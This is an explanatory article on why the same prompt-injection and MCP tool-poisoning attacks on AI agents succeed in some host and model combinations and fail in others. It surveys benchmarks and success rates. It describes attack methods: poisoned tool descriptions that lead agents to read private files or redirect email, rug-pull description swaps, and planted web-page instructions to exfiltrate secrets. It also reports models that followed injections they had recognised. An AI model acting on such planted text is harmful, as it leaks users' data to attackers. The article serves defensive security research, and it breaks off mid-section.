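# Why the same attack on an AI agent works on one host or model and fails on another

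## What a host, a model and an attack on an agent are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, in repeated steps, to carry out a user's task. The model only produces text. A separate program, the host, builds the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the same attack on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in two hosts. They planted misleading text in a tool's description. The attack succeeded in all 15 trials in fast-agent, an open-source framework for building agents, but failed in all 15 in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent.

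GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures don't show how current products perform. The difference between them still needs explaining, because the model and the kind of attack were the same both times. Its cause lies somewhere between the planted text and the harm, and looking for it requires a fairly exact picture of how an agent runs.

The underlying model is the language model that the host calls, named with its version. A platform is a host as users first get it, with its default model and settings. A configuration is the specific combination of host, model, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards that someone tested. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the host places before the user's request. A safeguard is any protection outside the model, such as a filter or an approval step. In these terms, Zhao and colleagues compared two configurations with the same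 underlying model.

### The parts of an agent

The attack in that experiment came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that hosts use to connect to outside tool providers, called MCP servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to a release post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

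The Model Context Protocol architecture page describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Cursor or the chat program Claude Desktop. Clients are connectors inside the host, which creates one for each server. Each client communicates only with its own server. A server is a program, on the user's machine or someone else's, that offers things for the agent to use.

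What a server offers comes in three kinds, and Model Context Protocol's *Servers*, a guide for developers, separates them by who decides to use them. A tool is an action that the model picks and calls, such as sending an email. A resource is read-only data that the application chooses to read. A prompt template is a ready-made message that a person selects by name, for instance from a menu. (MCP's own word for a template is simply "prompt", which invites confusion with the system prompt.)

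### One request, step by step

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) traces the traffic in four hosts by comparing OpenAI's logs of requests and responses with what the hosts did next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a similar cycle of requests, responses and actions inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks about the weather in New York.

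1. The host reads its configuration file. For a local server the file holds a command that starts a program on the user's machine; for a remote server it holds a web address.
2. The host starts or contacts the server through a client and asks for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the parameters that the tool accepts.
3. The host assembles the model's input out of the system prompt, the tool list and the conversation so far, including the new question. The tool list mixes the server's tools with the host's own, such as one for reading files.
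4. The host sends this input to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which here names the weather tool and gives "New York" as its argument.
5. The host carries out the call, perhaps after asking the user for permission. The server runs the tool's code and returns a result.
6. The host adds the result to the input and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer for the user.

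The second step has changed slightly since the 2025 experiments. It used to begin with a handshake between client and server, but the July 2026 version of MCP dropped the handshake and lets clients cache the tool list. Tool descriptions still reach the model's input by the same basic path.

The loop keeps planted text in front of the model, because each new query includes the earlier material and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Under the formal definition in *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of methods for testing agents against planted instructions, once an agent reads a contaminated result, every later context is contaminated too. One exception occurs in Codex, which replaces a conversation with a shorter substitute when it grows too long. It is hard to predict what will remain of a planted sentence after that.

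Very little of this is uniform across hosts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the exchange between clients and servers, but the MCP overview leaves applications free to decide how to use their models and manage the context they receive. The MCP specification sets out security principles, including the user's explicit consent before any tool call, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, a human who can deny a call. A server may also attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but each client decides how much weight to give them, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post.

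So two hosts can both follow the standard and still give the same model quite different text. In Codex, which ships with instructions written for particular models, a user who switches the model may also switch the instructions without noticing.

### Where attackers get in

A channel is the route by which attacker-controlled text or code reaches the agent. Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes a malicious MCP server that an unsuspecting user then installs, and they marked each point in the agent's workflow where that server can do damage. The table summarizes these points.

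| Step | What the attacker controls | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the configuration | The launch command or server address | The server gains far more access than it needs, or traffic goes to the attacker |
| Starting a local server | The start-up code | Hostile code runs on the user's machine at once |
| Listing the tools | Names, descriptions, parameters | Misleading text enters the model's input |
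| Adding a resource or prompt template | Its content and the code behind it | Planted text joins the user's request, or hostile code runs |
| Carrying out a tool call | The tool's code | The tool does something other than what it advertises |
| Returning the result | The text of the result | Planted text enters the next query to the model |

An attacker can use the last of these channels without owning a server, because a legitimate tool that fetches web pages or opens emails will deliver whatever someone wrote in them.

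The tool-listing channel is the least intuitive, because a tool's description looks like documentation, but the model processes it like any other input. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a server's text can influence the model before any of the server's tools are called. A description can also change after the user has approved it. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), an early disclosure from the security company Invariant Labs, calls this a "rug pull", in which a server behaves well at installation and later swaps in a malicious description.

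### Prompt-based and tool-centric attacks

Some of these channels carry text for a model to read, and others carry code for a computer to run. A prompt-based attack works only if the model follows planted text. A tool-centric attack causes harm through a tool's code or configuration, or through how the host handles them.

Prompt-based attacks on agents are mostly indirect prompt injections. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) makes the usual distinction between a direct injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt, and an indirect one, where it is in outside material that the system reads. When a user asks for something harmful, the model can refuse. In an indirect injection, as *PIPETTE* stresses, the user's request is innocent and the planted text is mixed in with data that the model must read to do its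 job. Refusing the whole request would stop the attack but leave the user's task undone.

Tool poisoning is a prompt-based attack in which the attacker plants an injection in a tool's name, description or parameters. Invariant Labs, which introduced the term in April 2025, demonstrated it on Cursor with a tool that claimed to add two numbers. The tool's description told the model to read private files first and pass their contents as an extra argument, and the agent did so. In a second demonstration, the malicious tool's description contained instructions about a different, trusted tool for sending email, and the agent redirected the user's messages to the attacker without needing to run the malicious tool.

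This counts as an attack on the model, even though the attacker wrote a tool. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates execution from exploitation. The server executes the tool, but the exploit happens when the model reads the tool's description and treats it as an instruction. If the model ignores the planted text, the tool only adds numbers and the attack fails.

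Start-up code is the clearest tool-centric case. A local server's code runs when the host launches it, and if that code steals files, nothing the model does afterwards can prevent the theft. Li and Gao found a subtler case in how the host Cursor handled tool names. When two servers offered tools with identical names, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had selected the other. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name to tell them apart, but ignored that prefix when running the tool. An attacker could exploit this without manipulating the model.

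Real attacks can combine prompt-based and tool-centric methods. For example, a flattering description may lead the model to choose a tool whose code then copies the user's data. A workable test is whether the harm would still occur if the model ignored the planted text. If so, perhaps because the user's task calls for that tool anyway, the attack is tool-centric; otherwise it is prompt-based.

### Where an attack can stop

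A prompt-based attack can fail before the planted text reaches the model. None of the three hosts in Zhao and colleagues' experiments let the model choose resources, so a malicious resource with an enticing description had no route to the model in those hosts, and the researchers had to test that attack separately. The hosts that Li and Gao surveyed fetch new tool descriptions at moments such as a restart or a configuration change, so a newly poisoned description may not reach the model until then.

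Text that reaches the model may still have no effect, because the model ignores it or refuses to act on it. These are different events, though they look alike in a results table. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks built on real MCP servers, has a category for ignored attacks. *MindGuard* (2025), a study of how to detect tool-poisoning attacks, describes these as cases where the agent completes the user's request and ignores the malicious instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another benchmark, divides failures into finer categories. One covers runs in which the planted text is present but the model's reasoning never mentions it, which gives no sign that the model saw a problem. Another covers runs in which the model cannot reconcile the text with the task and asks the user to decide, which suggests that it did see one.

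A model that recognizes planted instructions as abnormal may still follow them. Li and Gao found this when they read the reasoning that the hosts displayed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model.

If the model requests the harmful action, the host can still block it. By default, the hosts in Li and Gao's survey ask the user to confirm each tool call, but they also offer an "auto-run" mode that skips confirmation. Confirmation helps only if the user can see what they are approving. Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline show every parameter in their approval dialogs, but Huang and colleagues point out that long values run off the side of the window, so a user who does not scroll may approve a call that steals a password. Other safeguards also have gaps. Codex runs its built-in command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, but tools from MCP servers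 run outside it.

It is not always obvious what blocked a call. Li and Gao saw Claude Desktop decline some calls with a notice about its usage policy, and at other times show the notice and run the call anyway. They attribute the check to the host, but a refusal by the model or a filter run by the company that serves it could look much the same to the user.

Finally, an attack can fail when the action runs but does no harm. *AgentArmor* (2025), which presents a defence that analyses an agent's recorded actions, has separate labels for agents that carry out only part of the attacker's plan and agents that take the right actions with the wrong parameters. For example, an attack fails if the agent emails secrets to a mistyped address.

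Tool-centric attacks skip much of this path. Hostile start-up code does not depend on text reaching the model or on how the model reacts, so only the host's safeguards and the machine's limits can stop it.

### Counting successes

Researchers summarise all this in one number, the attack success rate: successful trials divided by all trials, under a stated definition of success. An attack that achieves its goal in 4 of 20 trials has a rate of 20%. For a prompt-based attack the rate is the product of four proportions:

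attack success rate = (share of trials in which the text reaches the model) × (share of those in which the model follows it) × (share of those in which the host runs the action) × (share of those in which the action does the intended harm)

Take two invented platforms, each facing the same attack 20 times.

| Trials in which ... | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| the attacker tries | 20 | 20 |
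| the text reaches the model | 16 | 20 |
| the model asks for the harmful action | 8 | 20 |
| the host runs the action | 5 | 4 |
| the action does the intended harm | 4 | 4 |
| **Attack success rate** | **20%** | **20%** |

For Platform A the product is 16/20 × 8/16 × 5/8 × 4/5 = 0.2, or 20%. Platform B has the same rate, but its model falls for the attack every time and its host blocks most of the resulting actions. If users of both platforms turn on auto-run, so that nothing blocks the action, and the other proportions hold, the rate rises to 32% on Platform A and 100% on Platform B.

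The figure also depends on which row the tester counts. *MCPTox* records the tool call that the model returns, and by that measure Platform A would score 40%. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents, counts a success only when the agent calls the malicious tool and data goes to the attacker. That rule is closer to the 20% in the bottom row.

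A rate of zero is harder still to interpret, because a zero at any one stage makes the whole product zero. The 15 failures against GPT-4o in Cursor could have happened because the planted text never reached the model, the model disregarded it, the host intervened, or the action misfired. If differences between platforms come mostly from how the model responds to planted text, the same model should give similar results on different hosts. If they come mostly from what the host shows the model and allows it to do, results should be similar across models on the same host. If the effect of changing the host depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction, security can only be rated for the combination of host and model.

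## The case that the model decides

A prompt-based attack works only if the model follows the planted text, so the model is the natural place to look for differences between platforms. Proponents of the view that the model decides also argue that models differ enormously in how often they follow such text, while most hosts do much the same thing, pasting the text into the prompt and running the model's output.

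Hosts can still stop an attack before or after the model's turn, but the claim is that hosts that do so are too rare, or too alike, to explain much of the variation in test results. If so, most of the variation in the attack success rate would come from one of its four proportions, the share of trials in which the model follows the text, and swapping the model should change the outcome far more than swapping the host.

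### How a model learns whose instructions count

A model receives all the parts of its input as one long sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, but they have no effect unless the model has learned to treat the text inside them differently. Developers therefore train models to do this. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026), a study of how warning labels affect agents, lists the main methods. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and both over whatever a tool returns. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate slots of the input. SecAlign uses preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the one that follows the legitimate instruction over the one that follows the planted text.

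A training example might pair a request to summarize an email with an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox. Training rewards the summary and penalizes the forwarding. After enough examples like this, the model usually treats commands in tool results as data. It may still follow one, because training only produces a tendency and no program enforces it as a rule.

Developers can make this training broad or narrow. They choose which attacks to include, where in the input to plant them, and how much helpfulness to give up, since a model that treats everything it reads as suspect is a poor assistant. Different choices should produce models that rank the same texts differently, and Han's own experiment shows such differences directly. Han planted a malicious tool along with a false memory that the user had already approved it, then attached a label telling the model to inspect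 the tool's code before using it. The label alone cut the share of runs in which the model at least partly followed the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%. Adding the false memory raised it to 61.7%. The label prevailed with GLM, while the memory prevailed with DeepSeek and MiniMax (all three are Chinese model families).

Training against injection probably protects some channels better than others. A model can learn to use the information in a tool result without obeying any instructions there. Treating tool descriptions the same way would make them useless, because the model has to follow a description to know when to call the tool and what to pass to it. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran into this difficulty in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, where their scanner for suspicious descriptions wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless ones. Six of those nine merely told the model to use a neighbouring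 tool instead. Position also matters, and in *MCPTox* the descriptions sit in the system prompt, the part of the input that hierarchy training ranks highest.

One experiment in *MCPTox* took planted texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. They almost never worked there. Against Qwen3-8b, a small Chinese model, with its reasoning mode on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. According to *MCPTox*, this is because a command in a tool result is the most recent text in the input, whereas a command in a description is one line among many, with no hint of when to act on it. An effective poisoned description specifies when its rule applies and gives a plausible reason for it, so it looks quite different from a command planted in a tool result. A model trained on thousands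 of those commands may have seen few false rules in tool descriptions, though this is an inference about training data that outsiders cannot inspect.

### One web page in five hosts

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests this view most directly, by running the same attack on the same models in several hosts. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who compared fast-agent with Cursor.) The researchers planted instructions on a web page to read a private file and email its contents to the attacker. The agent encounters these instructions when a user asks it to fetch the page. No tool in the chain is malicious. The researchers set every host to run tool calls without asking for confirmation, which removed the most obvious way a host could interfere.

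The tests used five hosts, which the paper calls clients: Cursor, Cline, Codex, the chat program Cherry Studio, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The planted text came in three styles: forceful, polite, and encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Each style got five runs on each pairing of host and model, so the table shows successes out of 15.

| Host | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
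|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | not run | 10 |
| Cline | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Cherry Studio | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **All hosts** | **0 of 75** | **0 of 75** | **11 of 75** | **12 of 75** | **45 of 60** | **53 of 75** |

The paper lists seven models, but the seventh is Cursor's Auto setting, which picks a model for the user. The attack succeeded in 9 of 15 runs with Auto.

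Zhao, Hou and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends primarily on the model's reasoning and safety training, and that a given model behaves similarly across hosts. Most of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 resisted the attack in every run, while attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every host that ran them. Pooling the results of the five models that ran in all five hosts gives a rough comparison. Successful attacks ranged from 10 in 75 runs (Claude Code) to 21 in 75 (Codex) across hosts, and from none to 53 across models.

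The conclusion that the model decides is wrong for GPT-4.1 on the paper's own figures. The attack succeeded against it in 9 of 15 runs in Codex (60%), but in only 3 of 60 (5%) in the other four hosts combined. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. With the other models, the attack succeeded in 12 of 60 Codex runs, fewer than in Cursor, Cline or Cherry Studio, so Codex isn't simply a weaker host. Something about the combination of GPT-4.1 and Codex made the attack work, and a tester who had tried GPT-4.1 only in Cline would have recorded no successful attacks.

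The zeros are also compatible with a low success rate. If the true rate were 4%, 75 independent runs would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The runs also repeated only three planted texts, so they provide little evidence of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 would respond to a fourth.

A second experiment in the same paper held the platform fixed and changed the tools. The researchers had surveyed 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed that 1,062 of them could serve at least one step of such an attack. From these they built ten chains and tried each one ten times in Cursor on its Auto setting. The attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials, with one chain succeeding 8 times and another never. The chain that always failed combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for naming music collections. Zhao, Hou and colleagues suspect that tools with so little in common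 make it hard to lead a model from one step to the next. So even if the model makes the decision, the attack's success rate varies with the tools the user has installed.

### Thirteen models against 464 attackers

Results from three planted texts depend as much on the texts as on the models. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, avoided that problem by letting anyone write the attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The competition ran for three weeks on a platform owned by the security firm Gray Swan and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

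Each scenario gave the attacker a conversation in progress, in which an agent was about to read an email, a file, a web page or something similar. The attacker filled a marked gap in that material, and the agent then took one turn. An attack normally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a second language model graded the reply. The organizers hid the models' names from participants and asked vendors to switch off any filters that they normally run in front of a model. Every model worked from the same prepared conversations, so the host was close to constant and differences in the results came mostly from the model.

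The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attacker succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. Uneven effort doesn't seem to explain the difference. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout, and models with more attackers did not have higher rates. When the organizers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, the ranking stayed broadly the same.

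General capability seems to explain little of why some models resist attacks better than others. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = -0.31, p = 0.3). Models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack, but if capability had no effect, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least that strong about three times in ten. Even taken at face value, the correlation would account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

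Dziemian and colleagues infer that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. They could not inspect the recipes, so they reached this conclusion mostly by elimination. A recipe's name also doesn't reliably predict its results. Meta entered SecAlign-70B, a model trained with the SecAlign method, and it placed among the open-weight models (those anyone can download), which were generally easier to attack.

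Attack success also varied by setting, which complicates the case that the model decides. Attacks worked in 4.82% of attempts on agents using ordinary tools, 3.13% on agents operating a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 2.51% on coding agents. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the computer-use rate was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with ordinary tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which look more like the data in the models' safety training. If that is right, the protection a model gets from training depends on how closely its input resembles what it trained on. The host writes a good part of that input, so it would also affect whether an attack works.

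The Arena's percentages don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Attackers saw far more of the conversation than a real attacker would, which raises the rates, but the count of attempts includes every half-finished draft, which lowers them. Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the competition and advised on its design, though it is hard to see how that could have tilted the ranking, since the models' names were hidden.

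### Are more capable models safer?

The models of 2025 did far worse against the poisoned tool descriptions in *MCPTox*, a benchmark of 1,348 cases built on 353 real tools from 45 servers. *MCPTox* tested 16 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Across the resulting 20 settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%. The highest rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini.

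More capable models were often easier to exploit. The proposed explanation is that the attack feeds on skill at following instructions, which is also what makes a model useful. The evidence for this is strongest on reasoning. Turning on the reasoning mode raised the success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, in the smallest from 14.0% to 41.8%. The evidence on size is patchier. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, which is hardly a staircase. (In the Arena's reruns reasoning seemed to help a little: Kimi K2 fell less often with it than without it.)

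This seems to conflict with the Arena, where capable models did slightly better, if anything. The way the attacks failed suggests how both results could be true. No model's outright refusal rate in *MCPTox* reached 3%. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text, and a weak model can do that by accident if it fails to connect a rule in one tool's description with a call to another tool. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the model is well trained or that it is not very capable. Capability may raise the success rate until training brings it down, in which case a mixed group of models would show no clear trend.

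Newer results fit that reading. When Shaikh and Montaruli tested poisoned tools in July 2026, the attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 valid tests, and the model explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. The attack succeeded 77 times against Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, which explicitly refused in only 17 of the 453 tests where the attack failed. It succeeded ten times against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of those runs the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

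### Nine hosts within three points

Those figures come from the largest test of the question so far. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 setups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven setups were agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building hosts, and the twelfth was OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Each agent had access to two MCP servers, an honest one with tools for files and web requests and a malicious one. The researchers planted a secret file and set up a web server to act as the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, if it read the planted file, or if the attacker's server logged a visit.

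Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid tests. Nine of the 12 setups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the bare interface at 25.3%, so eight frameworks offered about as much protection as no framework. A chi-squared test for differences larger than chance would allow showed no sign of any among the nine (p = 0.91). Shaikh and Montaruli treat that result as descriptive only, because the tests reuse the same models and scenarios and so are not independent. Across models, attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

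The frameworks' code explains the clustering. None of them checks the text of a tool description before passing it to the model, and their developers mostly think that is correct. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five security reports with four organizations, all of which declined them. LangChain, maker of the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library is supposed to pass information along unchanged. If most hosts work like this, only the model can prevent a poisoned description from leading to a harmful call.

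The study also has the best evidence that training choices drive the differences. Attacks succeeded in less than 2% of tests on each of Anthropic's newer models, compared with 12.5% to 14.5% on its previous generation. At the French company Mistral, the success rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for the newer, bigger Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli caution that their scenarios derive from published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks.

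There are three reasons to resist reading the nine-way cluster as proof that hosts don't matter.

Three frameworks fall outside the 23% to 26% cluster, each because of how it handles tools. AG2 came in at 4.6%, Pydantic AI at 16.6% and smolagents at 34.4%. With them included, the range is 30 percentage points across hosts and 49 across models. The model still makes the larger difference, but by less than the cluster alone suggests.

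Averages across models can also hide the effect of a framework change, since raising one model's rate by ten points and lowering another's by ten leaves the average unchanged. Across the nine setups, the median gap between a model's best and worst rates was 10.2 points, and the gap reached 36.5 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt and tool definitions. This is the right way to isolate the model, but it removes much of what distinguishes one finished product from another. Cursor and Claude Desktop have their own prompts, approval dialogs and filters, so the study's results don't show how those products would respond to the same attacks.

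Comparing the same model across studies gives mixed support for the view. Some rankings hold up well, but DeepSeek R1 is a major exception. Attacks on it succeeded in 70.9% of cases in *MCPTox* and in 45 of 60 runs on the planted web page, but in only 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The attacks, the tools and the rules for counting success all differed, and the exact version of the model may have too. The model may also have rarely managed to use the tools at all in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Its rate was identical in all nine clustered setups, which would be odd if its response depended on the details of each attack, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether agents could complete their ordinary tasks when no attack was present.

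The planted web page never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Arena, where attacks arrive in material that the agent reads, 1.0% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 14.5% in the study built mostly around poisoned tool descriptions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 1.3% in the Arena and 12.5% in that study. This pattern would be expected if training covers tool results better than tool descriptions, but the methods differ too much for the comparison to settle whether it does.

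### The newest models

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, in which attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts is more informative, because a real attacker can usually try again. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust to date on the external injection benchmark.

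*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, reports figures for GPT-6 and Gemini 4. It inserts attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data, runs ransomware or does similar damage. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to find models vulnerable, and it advertises higher attack success rates than other benchmarks. This is more a reason to doubt how high the rates are than how the models rank.

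| Model | Developer | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | – | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | – |
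| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | – | 91.4% |

The margins of error in FrontierBreach are about four points for the models near 10%, so GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models are effectively tied. The gap between them and Grok 4.5 is much larger than the margins of error. Successive models from one developer can also differ sharply. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. Moonshot's rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that upgrades only its agent's model may make the agent much more or much less secure.

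Model rankings carry over between tests better than rates do. Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both benchmarks in the table, by a factor of ten on one and about three on the other. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 rank in the same order on Gray Swan's benchmark and in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, even though the attacks and hosts differed. This is good evidence that resistance to attack is a durable property of the model, at least among recent models.

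The rate itself is much less stable. Claude Opus 4.5 had the Arena's lowest rate, at 0.5% per attempt. In a different Gray Swan test, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as using very strong attacks, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that the model was close to immune in some situations and quite weak in others.

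Some of the best recent results also reflect a platform more than a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, but describes this as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, made the model better at handling harmful requests than it was without a system prompt. This suggests that a host's text can change the model's behaviour.

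The widest spread in results for a single model comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier 2026 release. According to VentureBeat, without extra safeguards, all 200 injection attempts against it failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

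## The case that the host decides

The case that the host decides whether an attack works rests on the division of labour inside an agent. The model only produces text, while the host controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output.

An attack's success rate is the product of four proportions, and the host largely sets two of them: how often planted text reaches the model, and how often the actions the model requests run. By limiting permissions, the host also affects a third, how much harm an action can do. It can even influence the fourth, how often the model follows the planted text, because the model responds to its whole input and the host can change the text around an attack or how the attack is labeled.

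If a host has no means of sending email, planted text cannot make the agent email a secret, even if the model follows the planted instructions. If a host presents a stranger's message as the user's own request, even a well-trained model has little basis for treating it as suspect. If real hosts are often close to either of these extremes, attack results should vary widely when the same model runs in different hosts and be similar when different models run in the same host.

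The close agreement among nine setups in Shaikh and Montaruli's study doesn't refute this, because every setup had the same system prompt and tool definitions, and a fair test has to vary them.

### One attack, two system prompts

Zhao and colleagues found that a poisoned tool description worked on GPT-4o in a simple host they built with fast-agent, but not in Cursor. They tested that host and two finished products, Cursor and Claude Desktop, with five models: GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not every model ran in every host, so there were ten pairings. They ran each attack 15 times on each pairing that supported it, using a new conversation each time. An attack succeeded if the malicious server achieved its intended effect and neither the host nor the model blocked it.

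Six of the attacks succeeded every time on every pairing, but the poisoned tool description did not. Fast-agent and Cursor differ in their code, built-in tools and system prompts, so any of these could have caused GPT-4o's opposite results. Fast-agent's default prompt is a single short sentence that describes the model as a helpful agent. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with Cursor's prompt and ran the attack again in fast-agent. The success rate fell from 100% (15 of 15 trials) to 6.7% (1 of 15).

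This is the cleanest evidence that the host decides whether an attack works. Cursor's approval dialogs and other code cannot explain the drop, because the agent was still running in fast-agent. Changing the text placed before the user's request was enough to reproduce almost all of the gap between the two hosts.

The experiment has some limitations. Zhao and colleagues don't name the model they used for the swap, though the context implies GPT-4o. They took Cursor's prompt from an unofficial collection on GitHub, and it may not match the version that Cursor was running. They also didn't test which part of the prompt weakened the attack. A rule about tools may have weakened it, or the model may have given it less weight among many other instructions. Testing a third prompt of similar length, with no advice about tools, would have helped to separate these explanations.

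A protective prompt also doesn't make a host safe in general. In Cursor, the same attack succeeded against each of the other three models in at least 14 of 15 trials. Cursor also did slightly worse than fast-agent against a different attack, in which a malicious server imitated a legitimate service's name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that attack succeeded in all 15 trials in Cursor and in 10 in fast-agent. Zhao and colleagues again suspect the system prompt, but Cursor's prompt for Gemini was not public, so they could not repeat the swap.

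### Whose words the model thinks it is reading

The host also chooses how to present outside material. It can attach a document as a file, paste it into the user's message or mark it as the output of a tool. The text may be identical in all three cases, but the model gets different clues about where it came from.

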